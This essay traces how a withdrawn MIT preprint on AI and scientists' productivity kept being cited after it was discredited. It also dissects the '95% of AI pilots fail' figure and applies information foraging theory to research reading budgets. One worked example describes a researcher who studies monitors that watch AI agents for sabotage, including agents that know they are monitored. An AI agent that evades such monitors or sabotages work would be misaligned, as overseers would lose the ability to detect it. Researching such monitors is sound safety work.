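In November 2024 the preprint appeared on arXiv, its author presented it at an NBER seminar, and it was cited in testimony to Congress. Nature covered it on 3 December in *A firm randomly assigned its scientists AI* (2024). On 30 December Lahart (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal, in *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, that two leading MIT economists were raving about it. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said "I was floored." In the preprint's first footnote, its author thanked both economists for their guidance, so their praise was not an independent review. MIT's school of humanities, arts and social sciences publicised the praise on 10 January 2025, in Daniel's *Will AI help or hurt workers?* (2025).

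On 27 March the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) presented the preprint to members of Congress as one of three case studies. On 1 April Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited it in her speech *The transformative power of AI* (2025) as one of three studies suggesting that AI helps high performers most in complex work.

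By then the preprint was already in doubt, but the public had no way to know. According to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Dugan and Lahart, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, the computer scientist Charles Elkan emailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January to question the paper's integrity. MIT began a confidential review in early February. The congressional paper, Lagarde's speech and Quanta Magazine's long article on AI in science, *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (30 April 2025), all came out after the review began. MIT made its position public 19 weeks after Elkan's email.

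In April 2025, a policy researcher looking for confirmation of the result could have found it in Nature, the Wall Street Journal, a congressional briefing and a central banker's speech, all of which repeated the same preprint.

### What MIT did and didn't disclose

On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the veracity of the research. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussions.

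MIT had told the author to ask arXiv to withdraw the preprint, but the author had not done so, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where the author had submitted the paper.

MIT did not disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. It mentioned "misconduct" once, without details, and said the author was no longer at MIT, without giving a reason. It also didn't explain which data were unreliable or how it reached its conclusion. MIT's statement is enough reason to stop using the paper's numbers, but other researchers can learn little from it about how the problem arose.

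### Warning signs before and after the statement

Elkan thought the tool sounded too good for one a company had supposedly introduced in 2022. Elkan also knew of only two US materials companies that employed so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why a company with such a valuable tool wasn't boasting about it. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist, had been sceptical when the preprint appeared because a material's novelty is hard to define.

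The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post that a materials scientist published on the day of MIT's statement, mentions Palgrave's early doubts. The word "fraud" in its title goes further than MIT did, but readers can judge the post's technical objections separately. Other readers added more objections over the following days and months.

| Warning sign | When someone raised it | What a reader needed to check it |
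|---|---|---|
| The tool seemed too advanced for 2022 | Before the statement | Knowledge of machine learning |
| Very few companies were large enough, and none had announced such a success | Before | A web search to raise the doubt, the company's name to settle it |
| The novelty of a material is hard to define | Before | Knowledge of materials science |
| A large company had given one new doctoral student very detailed data about its staff | After | Ten minutes |
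| Almost every result was clear and fitted the same story | After | Ten minutes |
| Some marks of statistical significance contradicted the numbers beside them | After | Ten minutes and a calculator |
| One formula scored the quality of very different materials | After | Knowledge of materials science |
| The number of teams fell from 421 in an April 2024 draft to 221 in September | After | Unpublished drafts |
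| Corning and 3M denied running the experiment or sharing data | After | Answers from the companies |

Most of the warning signs that people noticed afterwards were already in the preprint. The arithmetic was the easiest to check. One appendix table listed an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105, marked as significant at the 1% level. An estimate normally has to be about 2.6 times its standard error to reach that level. This one was only 1.9 times its standard error, which is too small for even the 5% level.

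The table meant to show that the three groups were similar contains another contradiction. It reports that 34% of scientists in the first group worked on metals and alloys, compared with 20% in the third, but gives the largest standardised difference between any two groups as 0.04. A standardised difference is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the data vary. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no trait can't be more than about 0.5, so the difference must be at least 0.14 divided by 0.5, or 0.28, which is seven times the printed figure.

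A simple coding or typing mistake could produce either contradiction, and honest papers contain many such mistakes. If a referee had pointed out the contradictions, the author could have corrected the tables and the paper would have looked sounder. The very clean results were also only weak evidence of a problem, since a real experiment can have a large and consistent effect. A ten-minute check could therefore have shown that the paper was careless in places and that no outsider had confirmed its data, but not that the data were unreliable.

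To find that out, someone needed the data or the company's name. Even the denials from Corning and 3M rule out only the two most likely companies. In early 2025, an outside reader could reasonably have called the result "unverified", a middling grade like those intelligence services give to surprising information from a reliable source. Instead, many people seem to have treated the reputations of MIT and its professors as evidence that the data was reliable.

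The blog's author admits not opening the preprint when the press covered it, because its claim that AI had made researchers more productive seemed unsurprising. Readers tend to check surprising claims and accept plausible ones without checking. It would be safer to decide what to check by how much depends on the claim.

AI reviewers may not help much with this kind of problem. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tests whether language models can find serious errors in papers withdrawn from arXiv. The test excludes papers whose problems were unlikely to be visible in the manuscript, such as unreliable raw data or a bug in the code. That is fair to the models, but it means a high score would not show that a model can spot a paper with bad data.

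### Citations after a paper is withdrawn

Dozens of academic papers had cited the preprint by May 2025. Nobody seems to have published a count of later citations, but some of the earlier documents show how unevenly people correct the record.

The Congressional Research Service removed the case study in a version dated the same day as MIT's statement, and added a note explaining why. The removal also changed the paper's overall conclusion. The March version had reported that AI helped less experienced workers most in two studies and the most productive workers in the third, the preprint, probably because the tools differed. Without the preprint, the two remaining studies agreed.

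Quanta Magazine kept its article but added an editor's note at the top quoting MIT. Lagarde's speech was still on the European Central Bank's website in July 2026, with the original footnote and no correction to warn readers. The speech's argument may still hold, because it also cited studies of investing and running a business.

Retracted papers often go on collecting citations. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, a 2026 preprint, examined a random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 it could find in OpenAlex, a free index of research, 212 (53%) had been cited by work published a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had one such citation, but the average was 5.6 because some had far more. One paper had 637 of the 2,210 citations, and without it the average would still have been about 4.

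OpenAlex had marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so most of the citing authors could have known about the retractions. Some may have known and cited a paper as an example of bad research. The team tried to sort the citations by how they used the retracted paper, but its method failed an accuracy check. The 53% therefore counts every paper people still cited, whether or not they believed it.

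The MIT paper's case got far more publicity than most retractions, which should discourage people from citing it. But unlike the others, it never appeared in a journal, so there was no journal article to retract, and tools that look for retraction notices could miss it. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) reports that Clarivate, which calculates journals' impact factors, will stop counting citations to retracted articles. This gives journals less to gain from such citations but does nothing about preprints like this one.

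Language models could also keep repeating the claim. Much of the enthusiastic coverage came out before MIT's statement, so a model may have learned the 44% figure from several respectable sources and the correction from only a few. A researcher who asks a model for evidence on AI and scientific productivity should look up each study it mentions.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Another number associated with MIT became famous a few months later, but its problem was different. A July 2025 report on AI in business from MIT's NANDA project, which works on systems of AI agents, is remembered for the claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail. The sources of its data were clear: a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people from 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

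The figure came from a comparison of how far organisations had got with AI tools built for a specific task:

| Stage reached | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Considered a task-specific tool | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% |
| Put a tool into successful use | 5% |

The report counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. By that definition, 95% of organisations had not succeeded, but most of those had never run a pilot. Among the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots was about 75%. The report made the two failure rates easy to confuse because it also described the 5% as a share of pilots.

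Even 75% is uncertain. The sample was small, people at industry conferences don't represent all companies, and a pilot that was still running would count as a failure. A tool could also save staff time without anyone noticing an effect on profit. General-purpose chatbots did much better in the same report, with about 40% of organisations successfully deploying them. The evidence supports the claim that few of these organisations had yet seen a clear benefit from specialised AI tools, but not a forecast that nearly all company AI projects will fail.

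The two cases call for different checks. Asking MIT whether the data were real would not have exposed the problem with the NANDA study, nor would asking how the preprint defined a "new material" have exposed the problem with the preprint.

### Checks before relying on a striking number

For most papers, a researcher can do the following in about ten minutes:

1. Search for the title together with "withdrawn", "retracted" and "correction", and open the latest version.
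2. Look for anyone besides the authors who has seen the data or can confirm that the study took place. A footnote thanking famous people doesn't count.
3. Write the number out as a fraction, with what was counted on top and the whole group underneath, and note who decided what counted.
4. Divide two or three of the main estimates by their standard errors, and check that percentages and group sizes agree between the text and the tables.
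5. Leave the number out and see whether the conclusion changes.

In March 2025, the first check would have found nothing wrong with the preprint, but the second would have shown that the company was unnamed and that there was no outside confirmation. The third check was the useful one for the NANDA report. An AI summary is a poor basis for any of these checks because it may leave out the definitions and limits that matter.

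The last check shows whether more work is worthwhile. If the conclusion stays the same without the number, the researcher can drop the number or describe it as unconfirmed. If the conclusion changes, as it did for the Congressional Research Service, emailing a specialist in the subject the data describe is worth the effort. The preprint's best-known early readers were economists, who could judge its statistics, but a computer scientist was the one who asked whether the tool and the company were plausible.

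These checks can't catch a problem that becomes public later. Someone who cited the preprint in March wasn't careless for failing to predict MIT's statement in May. It helps to keep a short list of the numbers one's conclusions depend on, noting where each was used, and to repeat the first check before publishing and every few months afterwards. Checking 20 numbers at two minutes each takes 40 minutes.

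## A weekly reading budget worked through

Full reading, summaries, searches for earlier work and checks on striking numbers all compete for the same few hours a week. Information foraging theory offers a way to compare them. It draws on biologists' mathematical models of how animals choose food when finding and eating it takes time. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) applied these models to people looking for information and gave the theory its name.

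### Which kinds of item to take up

The goal is to get the most value per hour of reading. A paper's value depends on what the reader needs it for. The reader can measure value in any unit, such as hours of work saved, as long as they use it consistently.

Readers don't know what a paper is worth until they have read it, so they have to judge by type. A type might be "papers on my exact topic" or "AI summaries of papers from neighbouring fields". Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, explains the formula that Pirolli and Card published in 1999:

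R = (λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₖgₖ) / (1 + λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + … + λₖtₖ)

- R is the average value gained per hour, counting both scanning and reading.
- k is the number of types that the reader takes up, numbered from the most to the least valuable per hour of reading.
- λᵢ is the number of items of type i that turn up in an hour of scanning.
- gᵢ is the average value of one item of type i.
- tᵢ is the number of hours it takes to read one.
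- The 1 is the hour of scanning.

The reader starts with the type that has the highest value per hour of reading (g/t). They add the next type only if its value per hour of reading is higher than the R they already get from the better types.

Suppose a reader scans for an hour and finds one core paper, which is worth 10 units and takes another hour to read. The reader gains 10 units in two hours, or 5 per hour. A peripheral paper worth 3 units also takes an hour, so reading it would lower the average. A summary of it is worth only 1.6 units but takes 0.2 hours, or 8 units per hour, so it would raise the average.

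| Items read for each hour of scanning | Value | Total hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core paper | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| One core paper and one peripheral paper | 13 | 3 | 4.3 |
| One core paper and ten peripheral papers | 40 | 12 | 3.3 |
| One core paper and five summaries | 18 | 3 | 6 |

The number of peripheral papers doesn't affect the decision whether to read them, because ten times as many would also take ten times as long to read. Pirolli and Card compare them to junk mail, which isn't worth reading however much of it arrives.

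Summaries are worth reading only if their average value is at least 1 unit, since the reader could gain 1 unit by spending the same 0.2 hours on core papers. Suppose a misleading summary does 2.4 units of harm because the reader later repeats a false claim. Summaries would then not be worth reading if more than 15% of them were misleading. If misleading summaries had no value but did no harm, the limit would be 37.5%.

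The supply of better items does affect the decision. Bryant repeats Pirolli's example of a business owner who earns $10 from each order that arrives by email. Any email takes a minute to read, and one spam email in 100 contains an offer that saves $10, so reading spam is worth an average of 10 cents a minute. With two orders in an eight-hour day, the owner makes about 4 cents a minute from orders alone and should read the spam too. With one order an hour, the owner makes about 16 cents a minute and should ignore the spam. Similarly, if a core paper took four hours of scanning to find, the researcher would gain only 2 units per hour and should read the peripheral papers worth 3.

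### What the formula leaves out

*Foraging Theory* (Stephens, 1990) lists the assumptions behind the biological version. Two are doubtful for readers: that they know the average value of every type, and that rejecting an item takes no time. Rejecting 1,000 irrelevant titles at three seconds each takes 50 minutes. Having many irrelevant papers to reject can therefore make core papers slower to find, which lowers R and makes peripheral papers more worthwhile to read. A good screening tool has the opposite effect. If it cut the scanning time for each core paper to 15 minutes, the reader would gain 8 units per hour from core papers, and the summaries in the example would only break even.

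The formula has a mixed record with animals. Stephens and a colleague tabulated 125 studies and found only 11 clear matches with its numerical predictions, though most of the studies weren't designed to test those. Animals generally preferred the food with the highest value for the time it took, but they didn't follow the prediction that they should always take or always ignore a given type of food. Stephens notes that the model no longer makes this prediction if it allows even slight variation in an animal's choices.

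These results don't count much against the formula as advice, because a rule can be useful even if animals don't follow it exactly. But they are a reason to treat its cut-offs as approximate. If two types of paper have almost the same value per hour, the choice between them hardly matters.

### Reading in stages

Foraging theory also has a rule for when to stop reading a paper. The reader should stop once the paper yields value no faster than their average elsewhere. Someone who averages 6 units of value per hour should spend another hour on a paper only if they expect it to add more than 6 units, however good the first ten minutes were.

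Keshav (2016), in *How to Read a Paper*, describes a method that gives the reader two natural points at which to stop:

| Pass | Time for an experienced reader | What the reader does | What the reader can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 to 10 minutes | Reads the title, abstract, introduction, headings and conclusions, and glances at the mathematics and references | Say what type of paper it is, how it relates to other work and what it contributes |
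| Second | Up to an hour | Studies the figures and the argument but skips proofs | Summarise the paper and its evidence for someone else |
| Third | More than an hour or two | Tries to re-create the work from the same assumptions | Reconstruct the paper from memory and find its hidden weaknesses |

Keshav recommends stopping after the first pass if the paper is uninteresting, too unfamiliar or based on invalid assumptions. The second pass is enough for an interesting paper outside the reader's speciality.

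Keshav had used the method for many years but reports no test of it. *How to Read a Research Compendium* (2018) adapts the passes to papers published with code and data, and *InsightGUIDE* (2025) describes an AI reading assistant based on similar advice. *A Diagramming Technique for Teaching Students to Read Software Engineering Research Papers* (2024) criticises the method because all three passes deal with the text and not with the paper's conceptual structure. Its alternative starts with a close reading of the abstract. The paper reports teaching experience, so it doesn't settle which method works better.

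The closest experimental evidence comes from *Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009), in which students got articles of about 3,000 words and only enough time to read half. Each student skimmed the whole of one text and read half of another at normal speed, then judged after each whether statements about it were true. In two of four experiments, students did better on the important ideas when they skimmed. In the other two, skimming gave no advantage, and it never significantly improved their results on details or on inferences from the text.

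In two of the experiments, students were also more likely to answer "true" after skimming, whether or not the statement was true. A researcher who has only skimmed a paper may therefore be too willing to accept someone else's description of its findings. It's safer to reopen the paper before confirming what it found.

In one experiment, students did about as well when they read half of every paragraph as when they skimmed. Skimming may therefore help mainly by covering the whole text, rather than by letting readers pick out the best parts. However, Duggan and Payne's *Skim reading by satisficing* later reanalysed the eye movements and found that readers did focus on the most important information. The experiments used popular science articles, and a research paper with an abstract and standard headings is probably easier to skim.

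It is also uncertain whether readers should look over several papers before choosing one. Reader and Payne gave people four texts about the human heart and too little time to read them all thoroughly. Most participants read a text until it no longer seemed good enough, then moved on. With outlines, many more participants sampled the texts before choosing, but they learned no more. However, all four texts were about the right subject, and sampling should help more when most papers on a list don't deserve a full reading.

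### Two readers with five hours a week

The two readers below are invented, and so are the values. Both start on 4 January 2027.

| Weekly task | Technical researcher: minutes | Value | Policy researcher: minutes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check titles and abstracts that passed the filter | 30 | | 20 | |
| Make a first pass over promising items | 30 | | 40 | |
| Read two items in full | 120 | 18 | 90 | 18 |
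| Read AI summaries or extracts and check the quoted sentences | 60 | 10 | 60 | 12 |
| Look for corrections and earlier work | 25 | | 45 | |
| Check 30 randomly chosen rejects | 15 | | 15 | |
| Read something outside the plan or talk to a colleague | 20 | | 30 | |
| Total | 300 | 28 | 300 | 30 |

**The technical researcher** studies monitors, programs that watch AI agents for signs of sabotage, and has three standing questions:

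- Do monitors still catch sabotage when the agent knows about them?
- Has another field, such as fraud detection, already tested the same method under a different name?
- Has anyone corrected or failed to repeat a result that the current project depends on?

The main source is arXiv's artificial intelligence category, which receives about 1,400 papers a week. A language model screens them against criteria based on the three questions and passes about 60. The researcher also follows the Alignment Forum, one computer security conference and one curator who searches elsewhere.

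Scanning and full reading yield 18 units in three hours, or 6 per hour. Summaries yield 10 per hour, so adding them is worthwhile and raises the average to 7. After a first pass, the researcher therefore keeps reading a paper only if the next hour seems likely to add more than 7 units. In practice, a paper meets this threshold if it could change an experiment planned for the next three months.

The researcher gives an AI system the papers that are relevant to a question but don't meet this standard. The system extracts specific facts and quotes the sentences that support them. A colleague with the right training checks any difficult proof. The researcher opens the original before citing any paper. After 12 weeks, on 29 March, the researcher revises the whole plan.

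The checks in the last three rows of the table take an hour, which could otherwise yield about 7 units of reading. They have no value in the table because most weeks they find nothing, but discovering just once that the project repeats earlier work could save weeks.

**The policy researcher** advises a legislative committee that will vote on 12 February. The bill would require AI companies to let outsiders test their most advanced models. With six weeks, the researcher has 30 hours in all, and takes the standing questions from the bill:

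- Does its definition cover the models that legislators are worried about?
- Do outside testers find dangerous flaws that companies' own tests miss?
- What happened in places that already have a similar law?

The *International AI Safety Report* gives an overview and cites the original studies. The other sources are similar laws, submissions to the committee and a newsletter covering events since the report's evidence cut-off.

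The researcher reads the methods, results and limitations of any study that could reverse the advice or that supplies a number used in it. Even a small chance of reversing the advice can justify an hour of reading, by the same rule that applies to warnings. An AI system extracts the same details from every law and submission, such as who must comply and what the penalties are, and quotes the relevant sentences. A lawyer judges any disputed wording.

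These extracts raise the average from 7.2 to about 8.6 units per hour, but a researcher with a deadline needs more than a high average. Suppose one question is still open in the last week, and the researcher needs at least 5 more units to answer it. A government evaluation would certainly provide 6. A new preprint that takes equally long to read has an even chance of providing 14 or nothing, an average of 7. The preprint ranks higher under the formula, but the evaluation is the better choice because it is sure to provide enough. If the researcher needed 10 units, only the preprint could provide them.

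Animals seem to make a similar distinction. Stephens describes an experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, a small bird. Birds that were getting enough food preferred a steady supply, while those getting too little preferred a variable one.

The researcher should do most of the full reading in the first three weeks. In experiments by Wilkinson, Reader and Payne, people with less time spent more of it on easier texts. That is often sensible, but close to a vote it could lead the researcher to rely on briefs when a number needs checking in the original. The researcher revises the questions on 25 January, in case amendments have changed the bill. After 5 February, they consider only corrections and findings that could reverse the advice. The plan ends with the vote, because most of these items will lose their value then.

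### A random check on rejected items

Neither reader can tell from the accepted papers what the filter is rejecting. Companies that recommend articles have the same problem, because they see people's responses only to the articles they recommend. Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] PAPIs*, notes on a talk by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, describes how Yahoo avoided this problem by showing people random articles for two weeks.

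A researcher can do this on a much smaller scale. Each week, the technical researcher numbers the roughly 1,340 rejected papers and uses a random number generator to choose 30 before looking at any titles. The researcher judges those 30 from their abstracts and notes why the filter rejected any good ones. The sample has to be random because a researcher choosing by eye would pick interesting titles and overestimate the number of misses.

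After 12 weeks, the researcher has checked 360 of the about 16,000 papers the filter rejected. If two of those 360 deserved full reading, the same rate across all the rejected papers would give about 90, though the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 320. Over the same period, the researcher read only 24 papers in full.

Passing more papers would make things worse, even though this filter sounds terrible. The researcher would have to spend 90 minutes checking about 180 rejects to find each good paper, then another hour reading it. That yields 9 units in two and a half hours, or 3.6 per hour, compared with 7 per hour under the current plan. When there are more good papers than a person has time to read, a typical miss does little harm, because the reader spends the time on another good paper.

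Checking more rejects would become worthwhile if about one in 34 deserved full reading, or about 11 in the sample of 360. The papers just below the filter's cut-off may be better than the other rejects, so they're worth sampling separately if the tool gives scores.

The reasons for the misses may matter more than the number. If both missed papers used the term "insider threat" and the screening criteria mentioned only "sabotage", adding the first term might recover many similar papers with little extra scanning. One miss is enough to justify a targeted search for related work if that paper would have changed the project. Even if the sample contains no good papers, the rejects could still include more than 100, according to the calculation used for deciding when to stop screening.

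The policy researcher has fewer items to filter. If 150 arrive each week and 40 pass the filter, a sample of 30 covers more than a quarter of the 110 rejects. Missing a relevant law could make the researcher's advice wrong, so finding even one good item among the rejects is enough reason to search for others like it.

### Guessed values and lucky finds

Nobody knows in advance that a paper is worth 9 units, but a rough estimate is often enough. In the first example, a peripheral paper was worth 3 units and would have needed 5 to qualify. The reader could have underestimated its value by a third and still been right to skip it. For a type of paper close to the cut-off, the reader can score each paper after reading it and use the average of the last ten or so scores. An enjoyable paper can easily get too high a score on the day, so it helps to score the papers again at the revision date, when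 the reader knows which of them changed an experiment, a belief or a piece of advice.

Scores can't correct a mistaken belief about papers that the reader always skips, which is another reason for the random check.

Lucky finds are harder to value because they are rare. Suppose one in 50 papers from outside the plan is very useful. A researcher who looks at one a week has more than a one-in-three chance of finding none in a year, and might wrongly conclude that the habit is a waste of time. The technical researcher's 20 minutes a week add up to about 17 hours a year. If a lucky find saved half the time on a 400-hour project, one every ten years would justify the habit. If the usual benefit is only an interesting idea, the time is probably better spent on core papers.

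The formula can include lucky finds, just as it includes the one spam email in 100 that saves money. But the average depends heavily on how often lucky finds happen and how valuable they are, and the reader has little evidence about either. A small fixed allowance for them is a reasonable compromise, and it shouldn't grow with every anecdote about a chance discovery.

### Dividing the reading within a team

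A team can scan far more than one person. Pirolli, in *An Elementary Social Information Foraging Model*, describes a business intelligence agency that received about 600 magazines and journals a month. Each analyst scanned about 50 of them (roughly 500 articles) for their own newsletter. Analysts also passed on articles that suited a colleague's speciality, so each analyst received about 6 to 12 useful articles a month with very little effort. The analysts believed this reduced the risk of missing something important, but Pirolli reports no measurement of the effect.

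The formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of forwarding papers to colleagues. Suppose that four colleagues each scan a different source for an hour a week, and every source contains one core paper for each of them. Working alone, each would find one paper and gain 5 units per hour. If they recognise and forward 70% of one another's papers, each person gets 3.1 papers a week. Even if looking out for colleagues adds 15 minutes of scanning, and each person also receives six irrelevant papers that take five minutes each to dismiss, the average rises to about 6.4 units per hour. Colleagues can only do this if they know one another's standing questions and each person updates their own when a project changes.

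Colleagues may be less helpful for finding work from other fields. Pirolli reports a study by Sandstrom, who asked five experts in behavioural ecology how they had found the work they cited. Other people had recommended or sent them 30% of the items, and 69% of those were from the expert's core field. The experts had found 48% through their own searching and reading, and 61% of those were from peripheral fields. They therefore found about three times as many peripheral items themselves as they got from others. Five people are too few to generalise from, but a team of safety researchers who all read the same forum would probably have a similar gap. One member could cover computer security or law instead.

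Variety also helps in Pirolli's mathematical model, because a useful hint reduces the searching that remains, while a hint that repeats an earlier one adds nothing. Larger groups bring more hints but also more interference, such as messages to read and work to coordinate. With the numbers Pirolli chose for illustration, the best size was 7, but people still gained by joining until the group reached 45. Pirolli calls the model "surely wrong" in its details, so seven isn't a reliable target for a team. But the model suggests why a reading group can keep attracting members after it has become less useful to those already in it.

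A team can also estimate how many relevant papers its members miss by having two people scan the same source for a month without comparing notes. Suppose one finds 12 relevant papers, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second person found 8 of the first person's 12, or two-thirds. If the second person's 10 papers are also two-thirds of all the relevant ones, there were about 15 in total. Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same kinds of paper, so it works best with two people from different fields.
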